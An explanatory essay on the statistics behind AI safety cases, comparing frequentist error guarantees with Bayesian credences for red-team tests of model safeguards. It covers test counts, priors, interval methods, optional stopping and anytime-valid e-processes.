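# Should AI safety cases rest on frequentist error guarantees or Bayesian credences?

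## Safety cases and the two meanings of probability

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why people can accept the risks of a system in a stated use. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator who decides whether the system may operate. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have adopted the idea for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Readers of a safety case want to know how sure to be of its conclusion, and the answer is often a percentage, such as "95% confident". Statisticians give such a figure two meanings. Frequentists use it to describe how often a testing procedure gives a wrong answer over repeated use, while Bayesians use it to express a credence, which is a degree of belief in the claim itself.

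### From reactors to AI models

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which began writing safety cases after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor and had to do so by law from 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued more generally that whoever creates a risk should have to control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Then came the disasters. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%. (A before-and-after figure like that cannot separate the safety cases from everything else that changed offshore.)

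Early safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and they had no good way to fit these into the existing style of case. So they began to require an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

A badly prepared safety case gives no protection. After a Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, the investigator Charles Haddon-Cave called its safety case "riddled with errors" and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias as one recurring fault, where writers assume that the system is safe and collect evidence that supports that assumption.

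Safety cases spread quickly in AI. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

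Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model. Some of this is hard to avoid. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, whereas an aircraft designer works to a specification. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works, assessors fall back on random testing, red-teaming (a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system fails) and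 similar methods, which they judge to deliver "very low confidence". An AI safety case therefore relies more on test statistics than a reactor's does, even though those statistics are weaker evidence for an AI model than for a reactor.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A claim in this sense is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is anything, such as test scores or expert reviews, that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

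Goemans and colleagues use decomposition to break the cyber claim into two smaller ones: the model gives no real help to attackers who use familiar kinds of attack, and it poses no risk of new kinds. They also use substitution, which replaces a claim that can't be checked directly with one that can. For example, "the model is poor at finding security flaws" becomes "the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on these tasks". This works only if the tasks resemble real attacks. The template has a place for that assumption and another for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that the claim about new kinds of attack is supported by evidence but no argument. Their objection seems fair, because monitoring reports alone do not explain why the risk is absent.

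The template is for an inability argument, which claims that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of the same type, which needs evidence that a model stays below several capability "red lines". Developers can no longer make this argument for the strongest models. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to rest on its safeguards, and the reader will want to know how often those fail.

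Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. A statistical test requires a number, so suppose that a developer and a reviewer agree to call the cyber risk unacceptable if at least 1 in 100 skilled attempts to get help with an attack succeed against the deployed safeguards. This figure is only for illustration. A real threshold would depend on how much damage one success could do, and might be far lower.

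### A failure rate, and confidence in it

The claim is now that the safeguards' failure rate, itself a probability, is below 1 in 100. Confidence in that claim is a separate matter. Bloomfield and Rushby say a safety case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident its assessors can be in saying so. In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright distinguish uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty in the assessment. The failure rate is of the first kind, and would still be a probability if everybody knew it exactly. The assessors' doubt about the claim is of the second kind, and another month of testing can reduce it without changing the safeguards.

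A developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a very strong claim ("no cyber risk") with the weaker claim that the probability of a given amount of harm is below some ceiling. Confidence may be low in the first and higher in the second. A reader who sees only the ceiling or only the confidence can't tell which trade the developer has made.

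The claimed failure rate and the confidence in it also combine into a single probability of failure, which can be much higher than the claimed rate. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 and is not prepared to say anything more. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright work out the worst case consistent with that statement, which puts the 95% on a rate of exactly 1 in 100 and the remaining 5% on safeguards that always fail. The chance that the safeguards fail on the next attempt is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or just under 6 in 100, and almost all of it comes from the reviewer's doubt. This figure is a ceiling rather than an estimate, since nobody literally believes that the safeguards always fail. But the effect also appears with real assessors. In an experiment, 12 experts who judged a nuclear safety function were, as a group, about 90% confident that its probability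 of failure was below 1 in 100. The average probability from their judgements was still about 1 in 100, because they left a small chance that the true figure was much higher.

That calculation treats "95% sure" as a degree of belief. The 95% that comes out of a statistical test is usually something else.

### What "95% confident" can mean

Bloomfield and Rushby explain "95% confident" as expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. This could mean that the test approves one in twenty unsafe systems, or that one in twenty claims an assessor holds with this much confidence turns out false. Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sun have been wrong 1 time in 20, which fits the second meaning. Forecasters have that record because each forecast can be checked the next day, but frontier AI has no comparable record yet.

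The difference is easiest to see in one test. Testers try 299 times to get past the system's safeguards and obtain help with an attack, and they approve the system only if every attempt fails.

In frequentist terms, the null hypothesis, which the test is designed to reject, is that the system is not safe enough, meaning that its failure rate is 1 in 100 or more. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the system is safe, as Haddon-Cave would have wanted. A false approval happens when an unsafe system passes the test. If the failure rate is exactly 1 in 100, the chance of 299 clean attempts is 0.99^299, or 4.95%, and for any worse system it is lower. The test therefore provides a frequentist error guarantee that an unsafe system has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever its exact failure rate.

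Power is the chance that the test approves a system that is safe enough. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the power is 0.999^299, or about 74%, so about one such system in four would fail the test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the actual one if the null hypothesis were true, and testers calculate it for the borderline system. No successes in 299 attempts gives a p-value of 0.0495, while one success would raise it to about 0.20, which is weak evidence against the null hypothesis.

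A confidence bound expresses the same information as an upper limit on the failure rate. After 299 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 100. The 95% describes the method. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bounds they calculated would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not follow that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being right, though people very often read it that way.

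The guarantee also depends on what the testers leave out. In a safety case that rests on this sort of testing, Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) tightens the evidence from "passed N tests" to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". Under the looser wording, a tester could make a thousand attempts and report only the 299 that went well.

A Bayesian instead starts with a prior, the credence an assessor holds before seeing the results. For simplicity, suppose the failure rate can only be 1 in 1,000 (safe enough) or 1 in 100 (not safe enough). The likelihood is the probability of the actual result under each possibility, already given as 74% for the safe system and 5% for the unsafe one. The clean run is therefore about 15 times as probable if the system is safe. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio to give the posterior, the credence after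 the results. A reviewer who began at 50% ends at 94%. One who began at 10%, perhaps because earlier versions of the safeguards broke quickly, ends at 62%. To reach 95% on this evidence, a reviewer has to start at about 56%.

A test with a 5% limit on false approvals gives each unsafe system at most a 5% chance of passing, but it doesn't limit the share of approved systems that are unsafe. If a developer built only unsafe systems, every approval would be a mistake and the guarantee would still hold. Credences have the opposite weakness, because they can be high enough for approval before any testing. If a reviewer starts out 99% sure that each system is safe, a rule of approving any system with a credence above 95% would let every system through untested.

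Safety engineers used both kinds of probability long before AI, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes. They estimate component failure rates frequentistically, from many repeated trials, and can use Bayesian reasoning to carry a rate over from a familiar setting to a new one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, state that confidence in a whole safety case is a subjective probability, not a frequentist measurement, although test results can inform it. One document can thus include a "95% confidence bound" in its evidence and "95% confidence" in its top claim, with "confidence" meaning something different in each.

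Both calculations above multiplied probabilities across attempts, which assumes that the attempts are independent, so that for a given failure rate, the outcome of one does not change the chance of success on the next. If the 299 attempts are rewordings of a single trick, they are closer to one attempt than to 299. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that an assessor who assumes independence moves towards certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. The most cautious assessor with the same prior beliefs about the failure rate, but with doubts about independence, gains confidence more slowly, and that confidence eventually peaks and then falls. This is probably because a very long run without failures is also what one would see if the tests were all alike.

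Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that test cases and later cases can stand in for each other. Cards drawn from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes which cards are left. Attacks that a developer's staff wrote in two weeks are probably not exchangeable with attacks that criminals refine over months. If they are not, neither an error rate nor a posterior from the test applies to deployment without further argument.

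The person who signs off on a deployment wants to know whether this model, with these safeguards, is safe enough. A credence answers that question, but somebody has to choose the prior, and in practice that may be the company that wants to deploy the model. An error guarantee needs no prior, but it describes the test procedure, while the decision is about one system. Mistakes in either direction can do harm. A test with low power holds back useful systems, and Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-source model offline once copies are in circulation. Which kind of probability should a safety case for frontier AI rest on when it claims that the cyber risk is acceptable?

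## Reading the same test results as an error rate and as a degree of belief

In the example of 299 clean attempts, a system counted as unsafe if its safeguards failed at least 1 time in 100. Suppose the reviewer sets a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000 because one successful attack would do so much damage. The developer runs 3,000 tests, and the safeguards hold in every one. Assume for now that the tests are independent and represent the attacks the system will face in use. A frequentist and a Bayesian can both attach the figure 95% to this result.

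### 3,000 tests and no failures

The frequentist calculation works as it did for 299 attempts. A borderline system now fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, so its probability of passing all 3,000 tests is 0.999^3000, or 4.97%. No unsafe system therefore has more than a 5% chance of approval.

Solving 0.999^n = 0.05 for the number of tests n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the developer needs at least 2,995 clean tests to achieve this. Because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p for a small failure rate p, the required number is about 3/p. Conversely, n clean tests give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming and traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

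The test often rejects good systems. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the failure rate the limit allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure.

The Bayesian needs a prior. The example with 299 attempts allowed only two possible failure rates, but a real one could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the prior has to spread credence over that whole range. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a family of curves with two settings, a and b. The height of the curve at a failure rate θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and the distribution's average is a/(a + b). It is popular because updating it takes only addition. After k failures in n tests, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes the two settings as "pseudo-counts", as if the assessor had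 already seen a failures and b passes.

With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every failure rate is equally credible before testing. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 3001), and the credence that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^3001. For x = 1 in 1,000, that is 4.97%, which leaves a credence of just over 95% that the system is safe enough.

The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks. It assigns only 0.1% credence to failure rates below 1 in 1,000, and its mean failure rate is 50%. Most of this scepticism concerns terrible systems, though, which testing rules out quickly. After 100 clean tests, less than 1% of the credence remains on failure rates above 5 in 100.

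### When one test fails

Suppose one of the 3,000 attacks succeeds. The frequentist asks how often a borderline system would do at least this well. Its chance of no failures is 0.050, and its chance of exactly one is 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^2999, or 0.149. The p-value is therefore about 0.20, and the tested system does not pass. The Bayesian updates to Beta(2, 3000), which puts about 80% of the credence on a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

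Neither figure shows that the system is unsafe. A borderline system would fail three times on average, so one failure is a better result than it would usually produce. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000 is 2.2 times as likely as a borderline system to fail exactly once in 3,000 tests, and 4.5 times as likely to pass them all. The failure therefore weakened the evidence for safety but did not reverse it.

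If the plan had allowed one failure from the start, the frequentist would have needed 4,742 tests. The developer cannot make up the difference by running another 1,742 tests after seeing the failure, because a second chance to pass raises the borderline system's chance of approval to 7.6%. In practice the developer would probably repair the weakness instead. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for self-driving cars, a redesign after a failure can make the earlier data obsolete.

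### Why the numbers agree

The frequentist assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and added up the probabilities of all results at least as good as the actual one, while the Bayesian took the actual result as given and added up the credence on all failure rates of 1 in 1,000 or more. With a uniform prior, the credence that the system is unsafe after k failures in n tests equals the p-value for k failures in n + 1 tests. Zhao and colleagues report this constant one-test difference when they compare the two methods on road tests without failures. In this example, the Bayesian needs 2,994 tests without a failure and the frequentist needs 2,995.

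The match does not hold under the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard way to represent ignorance. This prior puts more weight on failure rates close to 0 or 1. After 3,000 clean tests it gives a credence of 98.6%, and it reaches 95% after only about 1,920. Neither prior is based on any knowledge of the system, and an informative prior could raise or lower the credence much more.

Even where the figures match, new information can change the credence without changing the p-value. Suppose the reviewer learns that the developer's last five systems all failed slightly more than 1 time in 1,000, and that this one is a minor revision of them. The reviewer's credence should fall well below 95%, but the p-value stays at 0.0497 because it describes what a borderline system would do in 3,000 tests, which the new information doesn't affect.

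Zhao and colleagues call the two meanings of confidence "radically different", but the meanings are easy to mix up, even in work on certification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a framework for certifying AI systems for regulators, describes the error rate of its test as the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the certified limit. That probability is a credence, which can't be calculated from the test results without a prior.

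### How many approved systems are unsafe

A regulator who reviews many systems wants to know what share of the approved ones are unsafe. Suppose the regulator tests 100 systems, and the test has a 5% chance of approving each unsafe system and an 80% chance of approving each safe one. If 90 of the 100 are unsafe, the test approves on average 4.5 of those and 8 of the 10 safe ones, so 4.5 of the 12.5 approvals, or 36%, are mistakes. If only 10 are unsafe, the same test makes on average 0.5 mistakes in 72.5 approvals, or about 0.7%.

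| Unsafe systems among 100 | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.5 | 8 | 36% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 40 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 72 | 0.7% |

The base rate is the proportion of unsafe systems among those submitted. With this test, one approval in twenty would be a mistake only if the base rate were about 46%.

A reviewer judging one system with no other information about it can use the base rate as a prior. Approval multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16. Odds of 9 to 1 become 9 to 16, a probability of 36%, as in the table.

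Nobody has a good estimate of the base rate for frontier AI, but a frequentist can fairly reply that the 5% limit on false approvals holds without one. The 80% power figure, however, depends on a guess about how rarely safe systems fail. In the 3,000-test example, a system has an 80% chance of passing only if it fails about once in 13,400 tests, far below the failure-rate limit. Ji argues from this sort of dependence that frequentist practice has always relied on prior assumptions. That is right about power, but the 5% limit holds even if the guess is wrong.

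The regulator could also demand more tests. If 90% of submissions are borderline and the rest fail 1 time in 13,400, requiring about 5,550 tests without a failure would cut the unsafe share of approvals from 36% to 5%, but only two-thirds of the safe systems would pass. The regulator needs an estimate of the base rate to work out how many tests to require.

### Who has to prove what

So far the null hypothesis has been that the system is unsafe. A regulator could instead start from the null hypothesis that the system is safe enough, and block it only when the results reject that hypothesis.

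The choice of null hypothesis greatly affects how often an unsafe system passes. If the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, the threshold for blocking it depends on how often a borderline system fails. A system exactly at the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 fails three times in 3,000 tests on average. It has about an 8% chance of six or more failures and about a 3% chance of seven or more, so a test at the 5% level would need seven failures to block a system. A system that fails 2 times in 1,000, twice the limit, would pass about 61% of the time. If the null hypothesis is instead that the system is unsafe, the same system would pass only if it had no failures, which has a probability of 0.25%.

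Under the reversed test, a developer can also improve a system's chance of approval by running fewer tests. With only 100 tests, two failures would block a system, but a system that fails 1 time in 100, ten times the limit, would still pass 74% of the time. With no tests, every system would pass. If the null hypothesis is instead that the system is unsafe, 100 tests are too few to approve a system even if it passes them all, because a system right at the limit would have a 90% chance of doing the same.

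Patra and Jha (2026) warn in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of reform in statistics, that "not significant" does not mean "no effect". Likewise, failing to show that a system is dangerous is weak grounds for calling it safe. They recommend that researchers who want to claim an effect is negligible use an equivalence test, which requires deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter and then showing that the real effect is smaller. The 3,000-test rule has this form, with 1 in 1,000 as the size that matters.

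So the verdict depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, a check for false signals found none among 20 components. The 95% upper bound on their rate was 13.9%, below the preset tolerance of 20%, so the protocol returned "safety confirmed". The statistics are correct, and the wording is limited to a bound under that sampling scheme. But the same data would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

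A Bayesian analysis has no null hypothesis, and the prior and the credence required for approval set the burden of proof. After one failure in 3,000 tests, reviewers who start from a uniform prior have 80% credence that the system's failure rate is acceptable. A reviewer who requires 95% credence rejects the system, while one who requires only more than 50% approves it. An assessor who reports the full posterior lets each reviewer apply their own standard.

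### Error bars for small evaluations

Few AI evaluations have 3,000 independent tests. Many have tens or hundreds, and there is little official advice on what to do with them. ExecutiveGov reports that a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors with their scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), meant for third-party evaluators, excludes both red-teaming and the interpretation of results from its scope. Individual researchers have given more specific advice.

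Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The usual 95% interval for a pass rate is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of tests. If every test has the same outcome, the square root is zero and the interval has zero width, so even three clean tests would appear to prove perfect safety.

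Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each type of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the data, also fell short. For a single pass rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval from the uniform prior or the Wilson interval, a frequentist method that keeps a sensible width when the answers are all right or all wrong.

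The main simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that they used as the prior. When the two match, a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. They also tested other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. But an error guarantee in a safety case has to hold whatever the true failure rate is, and correct average coverage doesn't ensure that.

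Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, looked at worst cases as well as averages for evaluations with 15 to 100 items. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against the bootstrap at this size. For comparing two models on the same questions, he found that a frequentist interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Most evaluators use neither approach, so the dispute matters little to them. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

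*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots intervene to protect a user, ran each condition 30 times and reported Wilson intervals because so many of the counts were 0 or 30. For a behaviour that never occurred in 30 runs, the interval is from 0 to 11.4%.

For a claim about rare failures, though, the Wilson interval is a poor choice. Arawjo's simulated pass rates stop at 98%, well below the 99.9% at issue here. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls to 1 in 1,000 after 2,703 tests without a failure, but a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 6.7% chance of passing them all, which exceeds the 5% the bound should allow. The Clopper-Pearson interval keeps that chance within 5%, and when no test fails, its one-sided version is the bound derived above. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this interval's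 coverage of the true rate as guaranteed but conservative.

Evaluators should also check whether their software reports one-sided or two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval reserves half of its 5% error probability for the possibility that the true rate lies below the lower end. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.23 in 1,000, so the system seems to miss a limit of 1 in 1,000 that it meets under the one-sided interval. More cautious methods require far more tests. *Bounding the Black Box* relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded measurement and does not exploit the rarity of failures. In its standard one-sided form, the inequality would require about 1.5 million clean tests to certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

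All of these intervals assume independent tests. When the tests are dependent, the resulting error can be much larger than the differences between the intervals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that produces many variants of each template. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

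The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives a factor of 7.7 for ten variants. If the 3,000 attacks were 300 ideas with ten rewordings each, and the same correlation held, they would count as roughly 390 independent tests. The upper bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a clean run, because all the results are the same. Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from earlier evaluations, which for safeguards would mean tests of earlier versions that failed often enough to estimate it.

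The count of failures may be wrong. Language models now grade many evaluations, and Arawjo shows that running statistics directly on their scores can produce false findings even when the models agree closely with human graders. He recommends having people grade a random sample and using it to correct the rest. In this example, if the grader misses one failure in five, the upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.25 in 1,000. A random sample would be unlikely to expose the problem, since 100 outputs from a system near the limit have only about a 10% chance of including any failures. Testers would do better to measure the grader on outputs already known to be failures.

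## Red-teaming that can stop at any time

The 2,995-test rule limits false approvals to 5% only if the developer runs it once and accepts the result. In practice, testers look at results as they arrive, fix what breaks, and then decide whether to continue. Statisticians use the term "optional stopping" for deciding when to end testing based on the results so far. Red teams can hardly avoid it, because a good attacker chooses each attack based on how the last one went.

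### Repeating a test until it passes

Suppose a system fails 1 time in 1,000, and its developer runs 2,995-test campaigns until one finishes without a failure. Each campaign has a 5.0% chance of being clean, so the chance of at least one clean campaign is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, in the first ten and 90% in the first 45. The developer can save money by abandoning each campaign at its first failure. It would then need about 19,000 tests on average to get 2,995 clean ones in a row, which is not many for an automated red team.

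A developer who submits only the clean campaign is reporting selectively, but the reviewer cannot detect this with any calculation on the submitted data, because a single honest test could have produced the same data.

A few reruns mainly let through systems whose failure rate is just above the limit. A system that fails 2 times in 1,000 has only a 2.5% chance of passing at least one of ten campaigns, and it would need hundreds of campaigns before a pass became likely.

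Stopping early within a single campaign causes the same problem. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect, checking the p-value up to 100 times and stopping as soon as it fell below 0.05. This produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. With unlimited checks, that share would approach 100%.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI red-teaming. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose software-based protection system needed a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands. The utility offered to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. If the system failed on any demand, the regulator wanted the fault repaired and the same test restarted. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that any system put through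 this test often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs anything.

A developer who commits to at most ten campaigns could keep the total risk at 5% by allowing each a 0.5% chance of passing a borderline system, which would take 5,296 clean tests per campaign. But red teams rarely know in advance how many attempts they will make, so they need a measure of evidence that stays valid whenever they stop.

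### E-values and e-processes

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler holds after betting $1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that give no advantage if the null is true. An e-process is an e-value that is updated after every test, and if the null is true, its average is still at most 1 whenever testing stops.

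The null hypothesis is again that the system fails at least 1 time in 1,000. Suppose the gambler bets that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the 1-in-10,000 rate divided by its probability under the 1-in-1,000 rate. A clean test multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or one tenth. If the system fails exactly 1 time in 1,000, the average multiplier is 1. If it fails more often, the average is lower, so the same bet is a valid test for every unsafe failure rate.

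Under Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, an e-process has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long testing continues. If a gambler who stops on reaching $20 did so more than 1 time in 20, the gambler would hold more than $1 on average, which the definition of an e-process rules out. A reviewer who approves the system once the e-process reaches 20 therefore has an anytime-valid guarantee, meaning that the 5% limit on false approvals holds whenever the tester chooses to stop.

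With no failures, the money reaches $20 after ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.999) tests, which rounds up to 3,327. One failure cuts the money to a tenth, so the clean tests have to multiply it by 200 instead of 20, which takes 5,884 clean tests. Two failures raise the number of clean tests needed to 8,441. The table counts all tests, including failures, and compares this rule with two fixed designs that have the same 5% limit.

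| Rule | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Chance of approving a system that fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no failures allowed | 2,995 | Not approved | Not approved | 74% |
| Fixed, one failure allowed | 4,742 | 4,742 | Not approved | 92% |
| E-process | 3,327 | 5,885 | 8,443 | 100%, if testing continues for long enough |

If the system never fails during testing, being able to stop at any time requires 332 extra tests. A borderline system has a 3.6% chance of passing 3,327 tests without a failure, and the remaining 1.4 percentage points of the error limit cover the chance that it fails some tests but passes later. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 4,470 tests on average to pass.

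The fixed design is itself an extreme bet that the system never fails. Each clean test multiplies the gambler's money by 1/0.999, which brings it to $20 after 2,995 tests, and a single failure leaves the gambler with nothing. For more than 30 years, clinical trial statisticians have used designs that let them change the sample size midway. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, prove more generally that these designs are formally equivalent to tests built from e-values. The two differ in emphasis, since trial designs are usually meant to use the whole permitted error rate, while e-value tests leave some of it unused so that testing can continue.

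A poor choice of bet reduces the test's power and delays the approval of safe systems, but it never raises the chance of approving an unsafe one above 5%. If the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is safe enough, the bet on 1 in 10,000 loses money over time because failures are too common. It has about a 51% chance of ever reaching $20, which is still better than the system's 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. A tester with no idea of the true rate can divide the initial $1 evenly over all the rates between 0 and 1 in 1,000, and then needs about 4,510 tests without a failure to reach $20.

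An e-process requires only that, if the system is unsafe, the next attack has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, given everything that has happened so far. This condition is weaker than independence, so testers can choose each attack based on earlier results, as red-teaming requires. But if they run out of ideas and send attacks that are unlikely to work, the condition fails and the e-process grows even though the safeguards are no better.

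The guarantee also requires a complete record of the tests. A tester who starts ten e-processes and reports only the best one is reporting selectively, and the test logs can help an auditor detect this. An e-process that is used openly can also serve as a contract, as in the approval scheme in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026).

### Testing again after a repair

After a repair, the old e-process no longer applies. Restarting from $1 gives each new version its own 5% chance of false approval, so a developer who submits ten borderline versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. A regulator who wants 5% to cover the whole series can raise the threshold each time. If the threshold is 40 for the first version and doubles for each later one, the permitted chances of false approval are 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never add up to more than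 5%. The number of clean tests required rises from 4,097 for the first version to 4,867 for the second and 5,636 for the third, and by about 770 for each version after that.

Littlewood and Wright instead counted the failures against the repaired system. Their rule assumes that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged, and it requires 99% credence, starting from a uniform prior, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This takes 4,602 demands with no failures, or 6,635 in total with one. If the failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 without failing, which is more than the 4,602 in the original test. If it comes on the 4,602nd, the system must complete only 2,033 more.

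Littlewood and Wright were uneasy about that second case because a failure had made the next test shorter. They preferred to set the requirement as a prediction, such as about 99% credence that the system will survive the next 46 demands. The first test is still 4,602 demands, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if that failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the next test is slightly longer than the first. The rule can be stricter because a prediction averages over all failure rates, including very high ones, whereas a bound depends only on how much credence lies below the limit.

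Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the system worse, as Littlewood and Wright acknowledge. I expect this to matter more for a language model than for their reactor software, because retraining a model to refuse one kind of attack can change how it responds to many others. The rising thresholds assume nothing about how one version relates to the next, so they do account for this possibility, but earlier success doesn't count in a new version's favour.

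### Audits that look for the weakest spot

So far the tester has wanted to show that a system is safe, but a red team usually tries to show that it is unsafe. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what a red team can conclude from a small number of hand-picked tests. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a chosen standard.

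They test two null hypotheses together. The model's null is that no failure mode exists, which reverses the null hypothesis used so far. The auditor's null is that the auditor's search method will find a failure mode within m tests and keep sampling from failing groups after that. Rejecting the model's null shows that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

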